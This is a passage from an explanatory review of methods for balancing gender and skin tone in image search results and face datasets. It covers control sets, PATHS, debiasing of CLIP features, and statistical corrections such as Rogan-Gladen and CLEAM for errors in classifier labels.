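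Balance on average seems good enough for a page of stock photos, where being off by two women in 20 harms no particular person. It may not be good enough for a shortlist of job applicants, but in that case the employer can ask the applicants instead of inferring their labels.

### Later work on uncertain group labels

Much of the later research concerns classifiers that make decisions about people, such as whom to lend to, rather than image selection. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) examines how incorrect group labels affect a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones in each group. Earlier work on that measure had assumed the labels were correct. Deepfake detection is one of the paper's two cases.

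Northeastern University's *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* reports that classifiers designed for noisy group labels, and others that use no group labels, could perform about as well as those that depend on them. That result may not carry over to image selection, because while a lender can treat groups alike without knowing who belongs to which, a selection procedure can't increase the number of women on a page unless some part of it responds to signs of gender.

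For skin tone, methods that use continuous measurements may be more useful. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) introduces a ranking algorithm for attributes that vary continuously, such as age or income, and argues that sorting people into bins discards information and adds arbitrary thresholds. Skin tone also varies continuously, and slightly dimmer light can change a person's group while shifting a continuous measurement only a little. The algorithm still treats the measurement as correct, so a badly underexposed photograph would distort the ranking.

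## Selecting without labelling each image

Fixed-label and probability-based selection both attach a guess about gender or skin tone to every image. Other methods use only an image's features, the list of numbers a neural network produces from it. Images that look alike get similar lists, so a program can compare images without assigning them to groups. Some methods compare each image with a few chosen examples, some compare images with one another, and some edit the features before the search.

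### Control sets

Celis and Keswani steer the selection with a control set of 8 to 24 images. For gender, it contains equal numbers of women and men, who should otherwise look as alike as possible in framing, pose and background. The same set serves every query. Their main method, QS-balanced, has four steps:

1. Give each image a query distance, which is small if the image fits the query.
2. Measure the distance from each image to each control image. The features come from VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of features.
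3. For each control image $F$, score every image $I$ in the collection, where lower is better:

$$(1-\alpha)\, d(\text{query}, I) + \alpha\, d(F, I)$$

4. Take the best-scoring image for each control image in turn, skipping duplicates, until the page is full.

The main tests used $\alpha = 0.5$. In the invented example below, the page shows four images for "engineer", and the control set contains one studio portrait of a woman and one of a man.

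| Image | Query distance | Score for control woman | Score for control man |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, man at a desk | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B, man on a building site | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C, woman at a desk | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| D, woman in a hard hat | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| E, man in a studio | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| F, man in a workshop | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Relevance alone would select A, B, E and F, all men. QS-balanced selects C, a woman, and A in the first round. In the second, it selects B for the control man and E for the control woman, because E's image has the same studio background as hers. The page has one woman instead of none, but a man fills one of the two places meant for women.

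The other version, MMR-balanced, fills the page one image at a time. It scores each candidate on its distance from the query and from the nearest control image, with a bonus for differing from the images already chosen. It reserves no places for any particular control image, and it is slower because it repeats these comparisons for every place.

### Results with control sets

The tests used the same collections as the tests of AUTOLABEL, which fills half the page with images of each inferred gender. MMR and DET, in the last two rows, use no control set.

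| Selection of 50 images | Occupations: anti-stereotypical | Occupations: dark-skinned | Occupations: similarity to query | CelebA: anti-stereotypical | CelebA: match the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 35% | 13% | 0.47 | 8% | 93% |
| QS-balanced | 45% | 17% | 0.38 | 23% | 88% |
| MMR-balanced | 45% | 15% | 0.39 | 17% | 87% |
| Control set only, query ignored | 48% | 15% | 0.30 | 49% | 22% |
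| MMR | 35% | 9% | 0.48 | 14% | 92% |
| DET | 39% | 15% | 0.43 | 13% | 90% |

The 45% average on Occupations can mislead, even though it is much higher than Google's 30% or AUTOLABEL's 36%. Men are the less common gender in 44 of the 96 occupations, so a program that returned 50 images of men for every query would score 46%.

Celis and Keswani also report that women made up 35% of the people in the QS-balanced sets and 40% in the MMR-balanced sets, compared with 45% in Google's results. If the two averages both leave out images without a gender label, combining them gives a rough split by type of occupation.

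| Share of women | Google | QS-balanced | MMR-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations with mostly men | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| Occupations with mostly women | 66% | 39% | 45% |

By this estimate, about five sixths of the gain from QS-balanced came from adding images of men for jobs that mostly women do. Women's share of the images for male-dominated jobs, which balancing is usually meant to raise, rose by only about five percentage points.

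QS-balanced barely changed the share of dark-skinned people, which was 17% against 16% for Google, although the control set had an even spread of skin tones. The share did vary less between occupations. Celis and Keswani attribute the low figure to a shortage of dark-skinned people in the collection. That is a fair explanation for single occupations, but not for the row where the program ignored the query. There it could choose any of more than 900 images of dark-skinned people, yet their share was only 15%.

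With QS-balanced, relevance fell from 0.47 to 0.38, a drop Celis and Keswani describe as "not very large". Ignoring the query gives 0.30, so QS-balanced lost about half of what the relevance score had contributed. Part of that loss may be artificial, because the score compares each image with Google's top ten results for the occupation, which mostly show the more common gender.

Control sets did better on CelebA queries that suit both genders. For "smiling", the share of men rose from zero to about a third, while accuracy fell by two points. For "receding hairline", the share of women rose from 12% to 38%. For "mustache", the page stayed all male, which is sensible, whereas AUTOLABEL had to fill half of it with women.

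These results come from the best of four control sets for each collection. All four made the Occupations results more gender-balanced than Google's, but the 17% for skin tone is the best case. The sets made for Occupations worked poorly on CelebA, so each new collection needs its own tested set. Larger sets of 100 to 200 images brought no significant improvement.

One advantage of a control set is that anyone can look at it. Celis and Keswani want users to help choose its images and the public to be able to inspect them. Because the method only reorders existing results, they suggest that a third party could offer it as a browser extension.

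### Whether similarity is classification under another name

Sorting images by the control picture they most resemble is very close to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each item the label of the most similar known example. QS-balanced does not record the label "woman", but anyone who knows which control image led to a selection could read that control image as a label. Denton and colleagues concede the same about their own proposal, since it still encodes visual signs of social categories.

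Using a control set means that no gender label is stored with each photograph for someone to publish or misuse, and a person who fits neither category need not be assigned to one. This answers part of the objection to labelling, but it does not address errors. When a classifier labels a short-haired woman as a man, a person checking the labels can find and count the mistake. If a control set is used and the image's features place her nearer to the control men, the effect on the page is similar, but there is no wrong label to find.

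The Occupations results suggest that the features caused such errors. When the program ran without using the query, it returned the same 50 images for every occupation. The published average and spread are consistent with a set of about 30% women, although women were half of the control set and about 43% of the people with a gender label in the collection. VGG-16 was trained to tell objects apart, so its distances probably depend heavily on clothing, pose and background.

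When Celis and Keswani put more women or more dark-skinned people into the control set, more of them appeared in the results. Changing the control set can therefore adjust a group's share of the results, but that share doesn't match the group's share of the control set.

Newer features would probably capture gender more reliably, though not necessarily race. In *EquiSteer*'s (2026) tests on generated images, gender labels based on CLIP's features matched those of GPT-4o, a larger model, on 98% to 99.7% of images. But CLIP often labelled White people as Latino or Asian, and it recognised only about half of the young people as young. A control set built on CLIP would presumably have the same weaknesses.

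### General visual diversity

A simpler idea is to select relevant images that differ from one another and hope that the people in them differ too. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) adds one image at a time, weighing its relevance against its similarity to the images already chosen. DET first keeps about three times as many relevant images as the page will show, then looks for the subset whose features have the largest determinant, the measure of spread that Pinterest also used.

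MMR left the share of anti-stereotypical images at 35%, the same as relevance alone, and lowered the share of dark-skinned people from 13% to 9%. DET raised the two shares to 39% and 15%, with some loss of relevance. DET did slightly better than AUTOLABEL, which used error-prone labels, without inferring gender. But neither MMR nor DET can be expected to produce a particular mix of people, because a drawing, an empty office and a close-up of a hand can also make a page visually diverse.

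Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized People Diversity*, found that diversifying by general image features can even backfire. They ran MMR on the features of CoCa, a model that, like CLIP, matches images with text. When human raters compared the resulting pages for the Occupations collection with undiversified ones, they more often judged the MMR pages to be less diverse in people. The collection includes many drawings and pictures in which people are small, and MMR selected for that kind of variety. The same method did very well on a collection made up mostly of close-up pictures of people.

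### PATHS and a wider notion of variety

Srinivasan and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted features that capture differences between people and little else. They also consider gender and skin tone too narrow a basis for diversity, since a page of images can vary in both and still leave out wheelchair users or people in non-Western dress. Their method, PATHS, builds the features in three stages.

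A focus group of 18 experts listed visible kinds of diversity and prioritized gender expression, body type, disability, nationality, age, religion and sexual orientation. A chatbot then supplied adjectives for these categories, along with 100 nouns such as "bride" and "doctor". CoCa converted every combination, such as "Buddhist doctor", into features. For each noun, the team used principal component analysis to find the 12 directions along which the phrases varied most, then averaged these directions over all the nouns. Keeping only the averaged directions reduces an image's features from 1,408 numbers to 12.

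Next, the team added places to the phrases, such as "bride at the beach", and removed three directions associated with the background. A simple classifier could still tell images apart by the people in them almost as well as before (a score of 91%, down from 97%, where 50% is chance). For differences unrelated to people, such as indoors versus outdoors, the score fell from 96% to 80%, so much of the background information remained.

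In the last stage, eight annotators in Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines judged 30,000 sets of three pictures, choosing the person in each set who differed most from the other two. One annotator from each country judged each set. The program adjusted the 12 numbers to match these choices. MMR then used the adjusted numbers to select nine of 100 images.

Annotators saw each page beside one selected by relevance alone and chose the one that showed more diverse people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which they chose the new page minus the percentage in which they chose the other. The team made the Diverse People Dataset from 100 searches and added about a tenth of its images specifically for their variety of people.

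| Features used for MMR | Occupations | Diverse People Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | +4 | +24 |
| All CoCa features | −31 | +56 |
| Skin tone and gender from classifiers | +31 | +42 |
| Text stages only | +28 | +52 |
| Human judgements only | +8 | +12 |
| PATHS | +58 | +54 |

PATHS was the only method that did very well on both collections. It also beat the skin-tone and gender version when annotators compared the two directly, by 34 points on Occupations and 14 on the other collection. For "bride", PATHS selected pictures of a woman in a wheelchair and a woman in traditional Chinese dress. The skin-tone and gender version selected pictures with more men, an example of the pointless variety that a fixed attribute can produce.

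The value of the human judgements is less clear. They seem to double the gain over the undiversified page on Occupations, from 28 to 58. But when annotators compared PATHS directly with the text-only version, PATHS won by about one point on each collection. The adjusted features also failed to reproduce the human ordering for 66% of the picture sets held back for testing.

The same pool of eight annotators supplied the training judgements and rated the results, so the method may have partly learned their preferences. They rated each page's diversity but not its relevance to the query.

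Annotators gave gender more weight than skin tone. In 100 sets of three pictures, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another in gender. Annotators chose the person of a different gender 81 times and the person with a different skin tone 11 times. In a smaller comparison, a hijab also counted for more than skin tone. Selecting images with features trained on such judgements could produce a page with varied genders and clothing but little variation in skin tone. The ratings would not reveal this, because they are not counts of the people in each group.

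Four years before PATHS, Denton and colleagues, a group that included three of the PATHS researchers, proposed asking people which images represented them. The annotators for PATHS instead judged how different strangers looked. Nobody assigned those strangers a religion or sexual orientation, but the adjectives direct the features towards visible signs of both. The EU's AI Act forbids systems to infer either trait from people's biometric data.

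### Removing gender from image features

Many researchers have tried to make search models ignore gender. As Kong and colleagues found with "engineer", the results then stay close to the collection's mix. The reason is that, for a fixed query, an image's score depends only on its features. If the features are independent of gender, the score must be too, so for any cut-off $t$:

$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{score} > t) = P(\text{woman})$$

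In an unequal collection, this rules out equal shares on average, but in a balanced one it works in the method's favour.

Full independence from gender may also be undesirable. If women are 45% of the people in the collection but 30% of those in its engineering pictures, even a perfectly accurate engineering score would be related to gender. Making the score independent of gender would mean selecting some irrelevant pictures of women or leaving out some relevant pictures of men.

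The experimental results only roughly match the argument. In the older occupation results, removing gender-related features left a gap of 38 images per 100, close to the collection's reported 40. Training CLIP to hide gender reduced the gap to 23. Making scores independent of gender cannot alone explain a gap so far below the collection's, so the training may have shifted scores towards the less common gender, or the reported gap for the collection may be too high.

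Later work mostly improves the removal. The method in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, from November 2025, first trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the features of labelled faces. The classifier's weights define a direction $u$, scaled to length one. The program removes each image's component along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

The method then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the process. Finally, it adds back to every image the average value for faces whose gender was unclear from the classifier's output. This requires labels for the training faces but not for the collection being searched.

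A simple classifier could identify gender from CLIP's features 95% of the time before the program removed any directions, 93% after it removed one, 68% after five, and 59% after ten. Guessing would give 50%. Removing ten directions for race also made gender and age harder to predict, which suggests that the features for these attributes overlap. The retrieval test removed five directions, so the features still contained some information about gender.

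That test used 1,000 Flickr30K photographs and captions without gendered words. It measured imbalance as skew, the largest value of $|\log(\hat{p}_g/p_g)|$ across groups, where $\hat{p}_g$ is group $g$'s share of the top 100 and $p_g$ is its share of the collection.

| Search model | Skew before | Skew after | Right photograph first, before | Right photograph first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 0.188 | 0.118 | 57.2% | 57.0% |
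| CLIP, ViT-B/32 version | 0.172 | 0.070 | 58.9% | 59.7% |
| XVLM | 0.236 | 0.186 | 80.8% | 79.1% |

The method reduced skew in all three models with almost no loss of accuracy, but a low skew means only that the shares of each group in the results are close to those in the collection. Suppose women are 35% of the people in a collection. A page with 29% women could then have a skew of 0.172, and a page with 33% could have a skew of 0.070. A page with equal shares of women and men would have a skew of 0.36, which is higher than the untreated model's.

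Removing gender information more thoroughly also helped little on the second model. An older method that replaces 100 of CLIP's 512 numbers with neutral values reached a skew of 0.074, although gender could still be predicted from the resulting features with 94% accuracy.

Some newer methods avoid labelled faces as well. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write versions of the query for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The method computes the differences between these phrases' features, then shrinks the image's and the query's components along those directions without removing them entirely. A theorem bounds how much this can change the match between image and query. The bound protects the relevance of the results but does not guarantee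 anything about who appears in them.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) describes another method that reduces skew in CLIP without training on attribute labels. Applying it to both images and text gave results between those from applying it to either one alone.

### Requirements and guarantees

The table compares the methods as a designer might when choosing between them.

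| Method | Needs | Aims for | Cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control sets | A small example set for each collection | A page resembling the variety in the set | That the page matches the set's shares |
| MMR or DET on general features | Image features | Images that look different | That the people differ |
| PATHS | A list of kinds of diversity and 30,000 sets of human judgements | Variety that viewers notice | A minimum for any group, or varied skin tones |
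| Gender removed from features | Labelled faces or text prompts | Scores that don't favour a gender | Equal shares from an unequal collection |

None of these methods can reserve 10 of 20 places for women, because that requires an estimate of which images show women. The methods suit a designer who wants more variety and can accept not knowing how much more there will be. A designer with a numerical target still needs labels or probabilities, at least for the images that might appear on the page.

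A search engine could both remove gender from the features and balance results with labels, since the two steps address different problems. If gender stays in the features, pictures of women may get relevance scores that are too low, and the women's half of the page may then contain the wrong pictures. Kong and colleagues applied their label-based method to ordinary CLIP scores and did not report testing the two steps together. They found that removing gender information preserved relevance for modest reductions in the gender gap, but relevance suffered when they tried to bring the gap close to zero.

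## Checking the balance of the finished set

However a program chose the images, someone still has to check who is in the finished set, and the classifier used for the selection can't do this. If a program takes ten images labelled "woman" and ten labelled "man", running the same classifier on them again will count ten of each, whether its labels are 99% accurate or no better than chance. The count might reveal a bug in the selection code, but it can't show whether the labels are right. Celis and Keswani reported exact gender balance for AUTOLABEL on CelebA, probably from a count of this kind.

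A separate tool can at least catch a serious failure. Nizam and Davis compared several methods for diversifying generated portraits, and estimated the skin tones in the finished pictures from their colours. With EntiGen, an earlier method, 77% to 93% of the portraits showed dark skin, depending on the type of occupation. The target was one third. The generator responded strongly to prompts for dark skin and hardly at all to prompts for light skin, which counting the prompts alone would not have revealed. However, the tool is sensitive to lighting, and Nizam and Davis did not use it to count skin tone together with gender.

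### Two benchmarks balanced with FairFace

Two benchmarks from 2026 illustrate current practice. Both relied on FairFace, the free classifier of race, gender and age.

*ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 640,000 images for testing programs that identify which AI model generated an image. The collection includes 4,000 photographs of real faces. The team used FairFace to choose photographs with a balanced mix of gender and race, and published charts of the resulting shares. People checked the real and generated images for visual quality, but the paper describes no human check of the gender and race labels, so the charts presumably use the labels FairFace assigned.

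The charts also cover only the real photographs, not the roughly 124,000 generated faces in the collection. Each of 31 image generators made 2,000 images for each of two face categories, working from written captions of the photographs. The instructions for these captions asked for skin colour, expression and hair but not gender, so the generated faces may not be balanced even if the photographs are.

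In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) generated 450,000 faces of invented people to test methods for making a model forget individuals. They labelled the faces with FairFace and drew 4,000 of them, with equal numbers from every combination of age group, gender and ethnicity. Another program then made ten new pictures of each person. Because this could change how someone looked, the team ran FairFace again and used the majority label. They don't describe any check of the labels by people.

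The second round of labelling guards against only some errors. If each of a person's ten pictures had an independent 10% chance of a wrong gender label, six or more would be wrong for only about one person in 7,000. The vote therefore corrects most errors caused by odd poses and shadows. But if FairFace labels a woman as a man because of her face itself, it will probably do so in most of her pictures, and the vote will also give the wrong label.

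In any collection, the labels are least reliable for rare combinations. If only 450 of the 450,000 faces belong to one combination, and FairFace wrongly assigns one in a thousand of the others to it, FairFace would add about 450 wrong faces, roughly as many as there are real members.

Wrong labels would also distort the benchmark's fairness score, which compares a model's answers about one group with its answers about everyone else. If the errors are unrelated to the answers, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $p - \ell$, the label precision minus the leakage rate. With a precision of 90% and a leakage rate of 2%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.8 points.

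Either set could still be balanced. FairFace has labeled gender very accurately in some tests with generated faces, and at 99% accuracy, a set with equal numbers of each gender label would be close to balanced. But the papers give no evidence that it was as accurate on these faces, and race is harder to label.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports a test of FairFace and two other classifiers on 1,832 generated faces whose race and gender the prompt had specified. It gives how often each classifier was right, how often its answer was unusable, and, separately, how closely the classifiers agreed with one another. Agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender), although one of the three got race wrong for 12% of the faces.

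### Checks by people

The sound way to check a set's balance is to have people label the images after the selection. On a page of 20, they can label every image, which leaves no sampling error. For a dataset, they can label a random sample from each half, as divided by the classifier's labels, following the same rules used to test the classifier on a collection.

The table gives the 95% margin of error for women's share of a large set, in percentage points either way. For a simple random sample of $n$ images from a set that is about half women, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$. The last two columns are for samples with half the images drawn from each label, in a set with equal numbers of each label.

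| Images labelled by people | Plain random sample | From each half, if 95% of labels are right | From each half, if only 50% of "woman" labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Sampling each half separately is more precise because the number of images with each label is already known. Even a sample of 50 images would reveal a large error, such as a set labeled 50% women that is actually 25% women. Telling 50% from 45% takes a few hundred images, unless the labels are very accurate.

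Here is an invented example. A dataset has 4,000 faces with equal gender labels, and people label 200 from each half.

| What people saw | Of 200 labelled "woman" | Of 200 labelled "man" | Estimated share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned women | 132 | 2 | 33.5% |
| Darker-skinned women | 38 | 4 | 10.5% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 8 | 118 | 31.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 10 | 70 | 20.0% |
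| Cannot tell | 12 | 6 | 4.5% |

Women make up 44% of the set, plus or minus three percentage points. Even if every unclear image showed a woman, the share would be only 48.5%. The shortfall is among darker-skinned people, only about a third of whom are women, compared with slightly more than half of lighter-skinned people. This difference appears only when gender and skin tone are counted together, not in separate totals for each.

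The 400 images are enough to estimate the share of each of four combinations to within about four percentage points. Two genders and six Fitzpatrick types would make 12 combinations, with only about 33 images each even if all were equally common.

None of these margins accounts for mistakes in the labels. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used a margin of 9.8 points, the value for 100 images, to mark 16 of 80 combinations of occupation and image generator as too close to equal shares to be conclusive. That margin covers only chance, not errors in the DeepFace labels used to calculate the shares. The paper also acknowledges that its hand check, done by a single reviewer, does not measure how far people agree.

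A human check can also show which way a classifier errs. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), the classifier labelled more images Hispanic than either of two human labellers did. The researchers warn that this limits the accuracy of their comparison with population shares. They add that a generated face has no true race, so the human labels are a second opinion rather than a gold standard.

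Other audits argue that their findings are too large for classifier errors to explain. According to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, FairFace would have had to mislabel a large proportion of non-White faces as White to produce the result. This is a reasonable defence of a large imbalance, but it doesn't work for a claim of balance, because the claimed difference is close to zero and even modest errors can hide a real one.

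### Correcting for a known error rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which dates from 1978. It uses two error rates. For the label "woman", sensitivity is the share of women who get the label, and specificity is the share of men who do not. If women's true share is $\pi$, the classifier labels some of the women correctly and adds some of the men by mistake:

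$$\text{labelled share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{labelled share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the earlier collection of 1,000 images, both rates were 95% and the classifier labelled 9.5% of the images "woman". The formula gives (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05, which is the true share of women.

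In practice someone has to estimate the two rates, and for a rare group this adds a lot of uncertainty. If the estimates came from 200 images of women and 200 of men, the corrected 5% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. Edwards and colleagues give a more extreme case, a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 5.3% tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the data on the test's errors included only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

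The correction fails when a program has selected the set by label. For the page of 100 images with 50 labelled "woman", it gives (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.9 = 50%, but the page has about 25 women. The formula can return an impossible result, below 0% or above 100%, when the error rates don't fit the set, but here the result looks plausible.

The reason is that selection has changed the error rates.

| | Whole collection | Page with equal labels |
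|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 95% | 67% |
| Label precision | 50% | 50% |
| Leakage rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The program took 50 of the 95 images labelled "woman" but only 50 of the 905 labelled "man", so a man mislabelled "woman" was almost ten times as likely to appear on the page as a man labelled correctly. As a result, one in three men on the page has the wrong label, compared with one in 20 in the collection.

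This breaks Edwards and colleagues' condition that the error rates must be "transportable" to the data being corrected. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020) likewise requires unbiased accuracy estimates for the given application.

The right correction for a selected set is the earlier formula for its true share, which uses precision and leakage. For this page it gives

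$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.003 = 0.25$$

Precision and leakage stayed the same in this example because the program chose at random among the images with each label. But precision depends on the mix of people, so the 95% precision this classifier would have on a balanced benchmark would be badly wrong for this page. Real selections also favour relevant images, which can change all four rates, so precision and leakage should come from human labels on a sample of the selected set. The 44% estimate in the example with 4,000 faces comes from this correction, with a precision of 85% and a leakage rate of 3%.

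### Research on measuring group shares

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested how far classifier errors distort counts of women and men in generated faces. Mechanical Turk workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. The researchers compared several classifiers' counts with those from the human labels.

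| Images and classifier | Women, human labels | Women, classifier | Women, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 faces, ResNet-18 (97% accurate) | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 faces, VGG-16 (86% accurate) | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual", CLIP (99% accurate) | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person", CLIP (99% accurate) | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

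The weakest classifier made a set with nearly two women for every man look almost balanced. Teo and colleagues' correction, CLEAM, is essentially the epidemiologists' formula, although applying that formula to the paper's rounded inputs gives results that differ from the published ones by up to a percentage point. The team measured the classifiers' error rates on real portraits and found that they held well enough for generated ones. The rates could carry over because nobody had selected the generated faces by label.

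Teo and colleagues also warn that some published improvements in fairness, of 0.3% to 2.4%, are smaller than the measurement error of about 5% that they found with an accurate classifier. This comparison is a little unfair, because much of the error cancels when one classifier with the same error rates measures two generators. The measured difference between the generators is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For ResNet-18 that factor is 0.93, so a real improvement would look slightly smaller than it was.

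*Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples* (Keswani and Celis, 2021) presents DivScore, a method for estimating a collection's balance without labelling any of its images. DivScore compares the collection with a control set of about 50 labelled examples, half from each group. It first calculates the average similarity between control images from the same group and between control images from different groups. Suppose these averages are 1.35 and 1.00. If the collection's average similarity to the control women is 1.09, about a quarter of the way from 1.00 to 1.35, the method estimates that about a quarter of the collection shows women. It repeats this for men and reports the difference between the two shares.

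Keswani and Celis tested the method on the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades, in sets of 500 with known shares of each group. For gender, the estimates were close to the truth. For skin tone, they were right on average but varied widely between control sets, because the image features hardly separated the groups. The gap in average similarity was 0.35 for gender and 0.08 for skin tone. Choosing control images that best distinguish the groups raised these figures to 0.96 and 0.34 and made the estimates vary less, though it could bias them.

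Labelling a random sample of the collection gave a smaller error for skin tone than using randomly chosen control images. Keswani and Celis object that someone must draw and label a new sample for every collection, while one control set can be used for many. That is a good reason to use DivScore to monitor thousands of result pages, but not to certify one finished dataset.

DivScore also assumes that, within each group, the control images resemble the images under audit. Selection by inferred label can break this assumption. The men in the "woman" half of a set are there because their appearance led a classifier to label them as women, and DivScore may rate them as similar to the control women for the same reason. Jaenich and colleagues' 2025 work on estimating group shares in rankings continues this line of research. Any such method needs something to stay constant between the labelled examples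 and the new set.

### What a balance claim should state

A reader can judge a claim of balance only if it comes with the following:

- The attribute and the target, for example perceived gender in equal shares, with the skin-tone scale and any merging of its steps.
- The classifier and threshold behind the selection, and whether the published shares come from the same labels.
- The exact set that the claim covers. If someone edited the images or generated new ones from them, the check has to come afterwards.
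- How many images people labelled, how the sample was drawn, how many people judged each image, how often they disagreed and how often they could not tell.
- The precision and leakage rate for each label within the selected set.
- The share of each combination of gender and skin tone, with its margin of error, and the number of images that have no usable label.

The invented dataset of 4,000 faces has equal numbers of faces inferred to be women and men. In a check of 400 images, however, people judged that 44% (±3 points) showed women and 51.5% showed men, and they could not tell for the other 4.5%. Darker-skinned women made up 10.5% of the set and darker-skinned men 20%.
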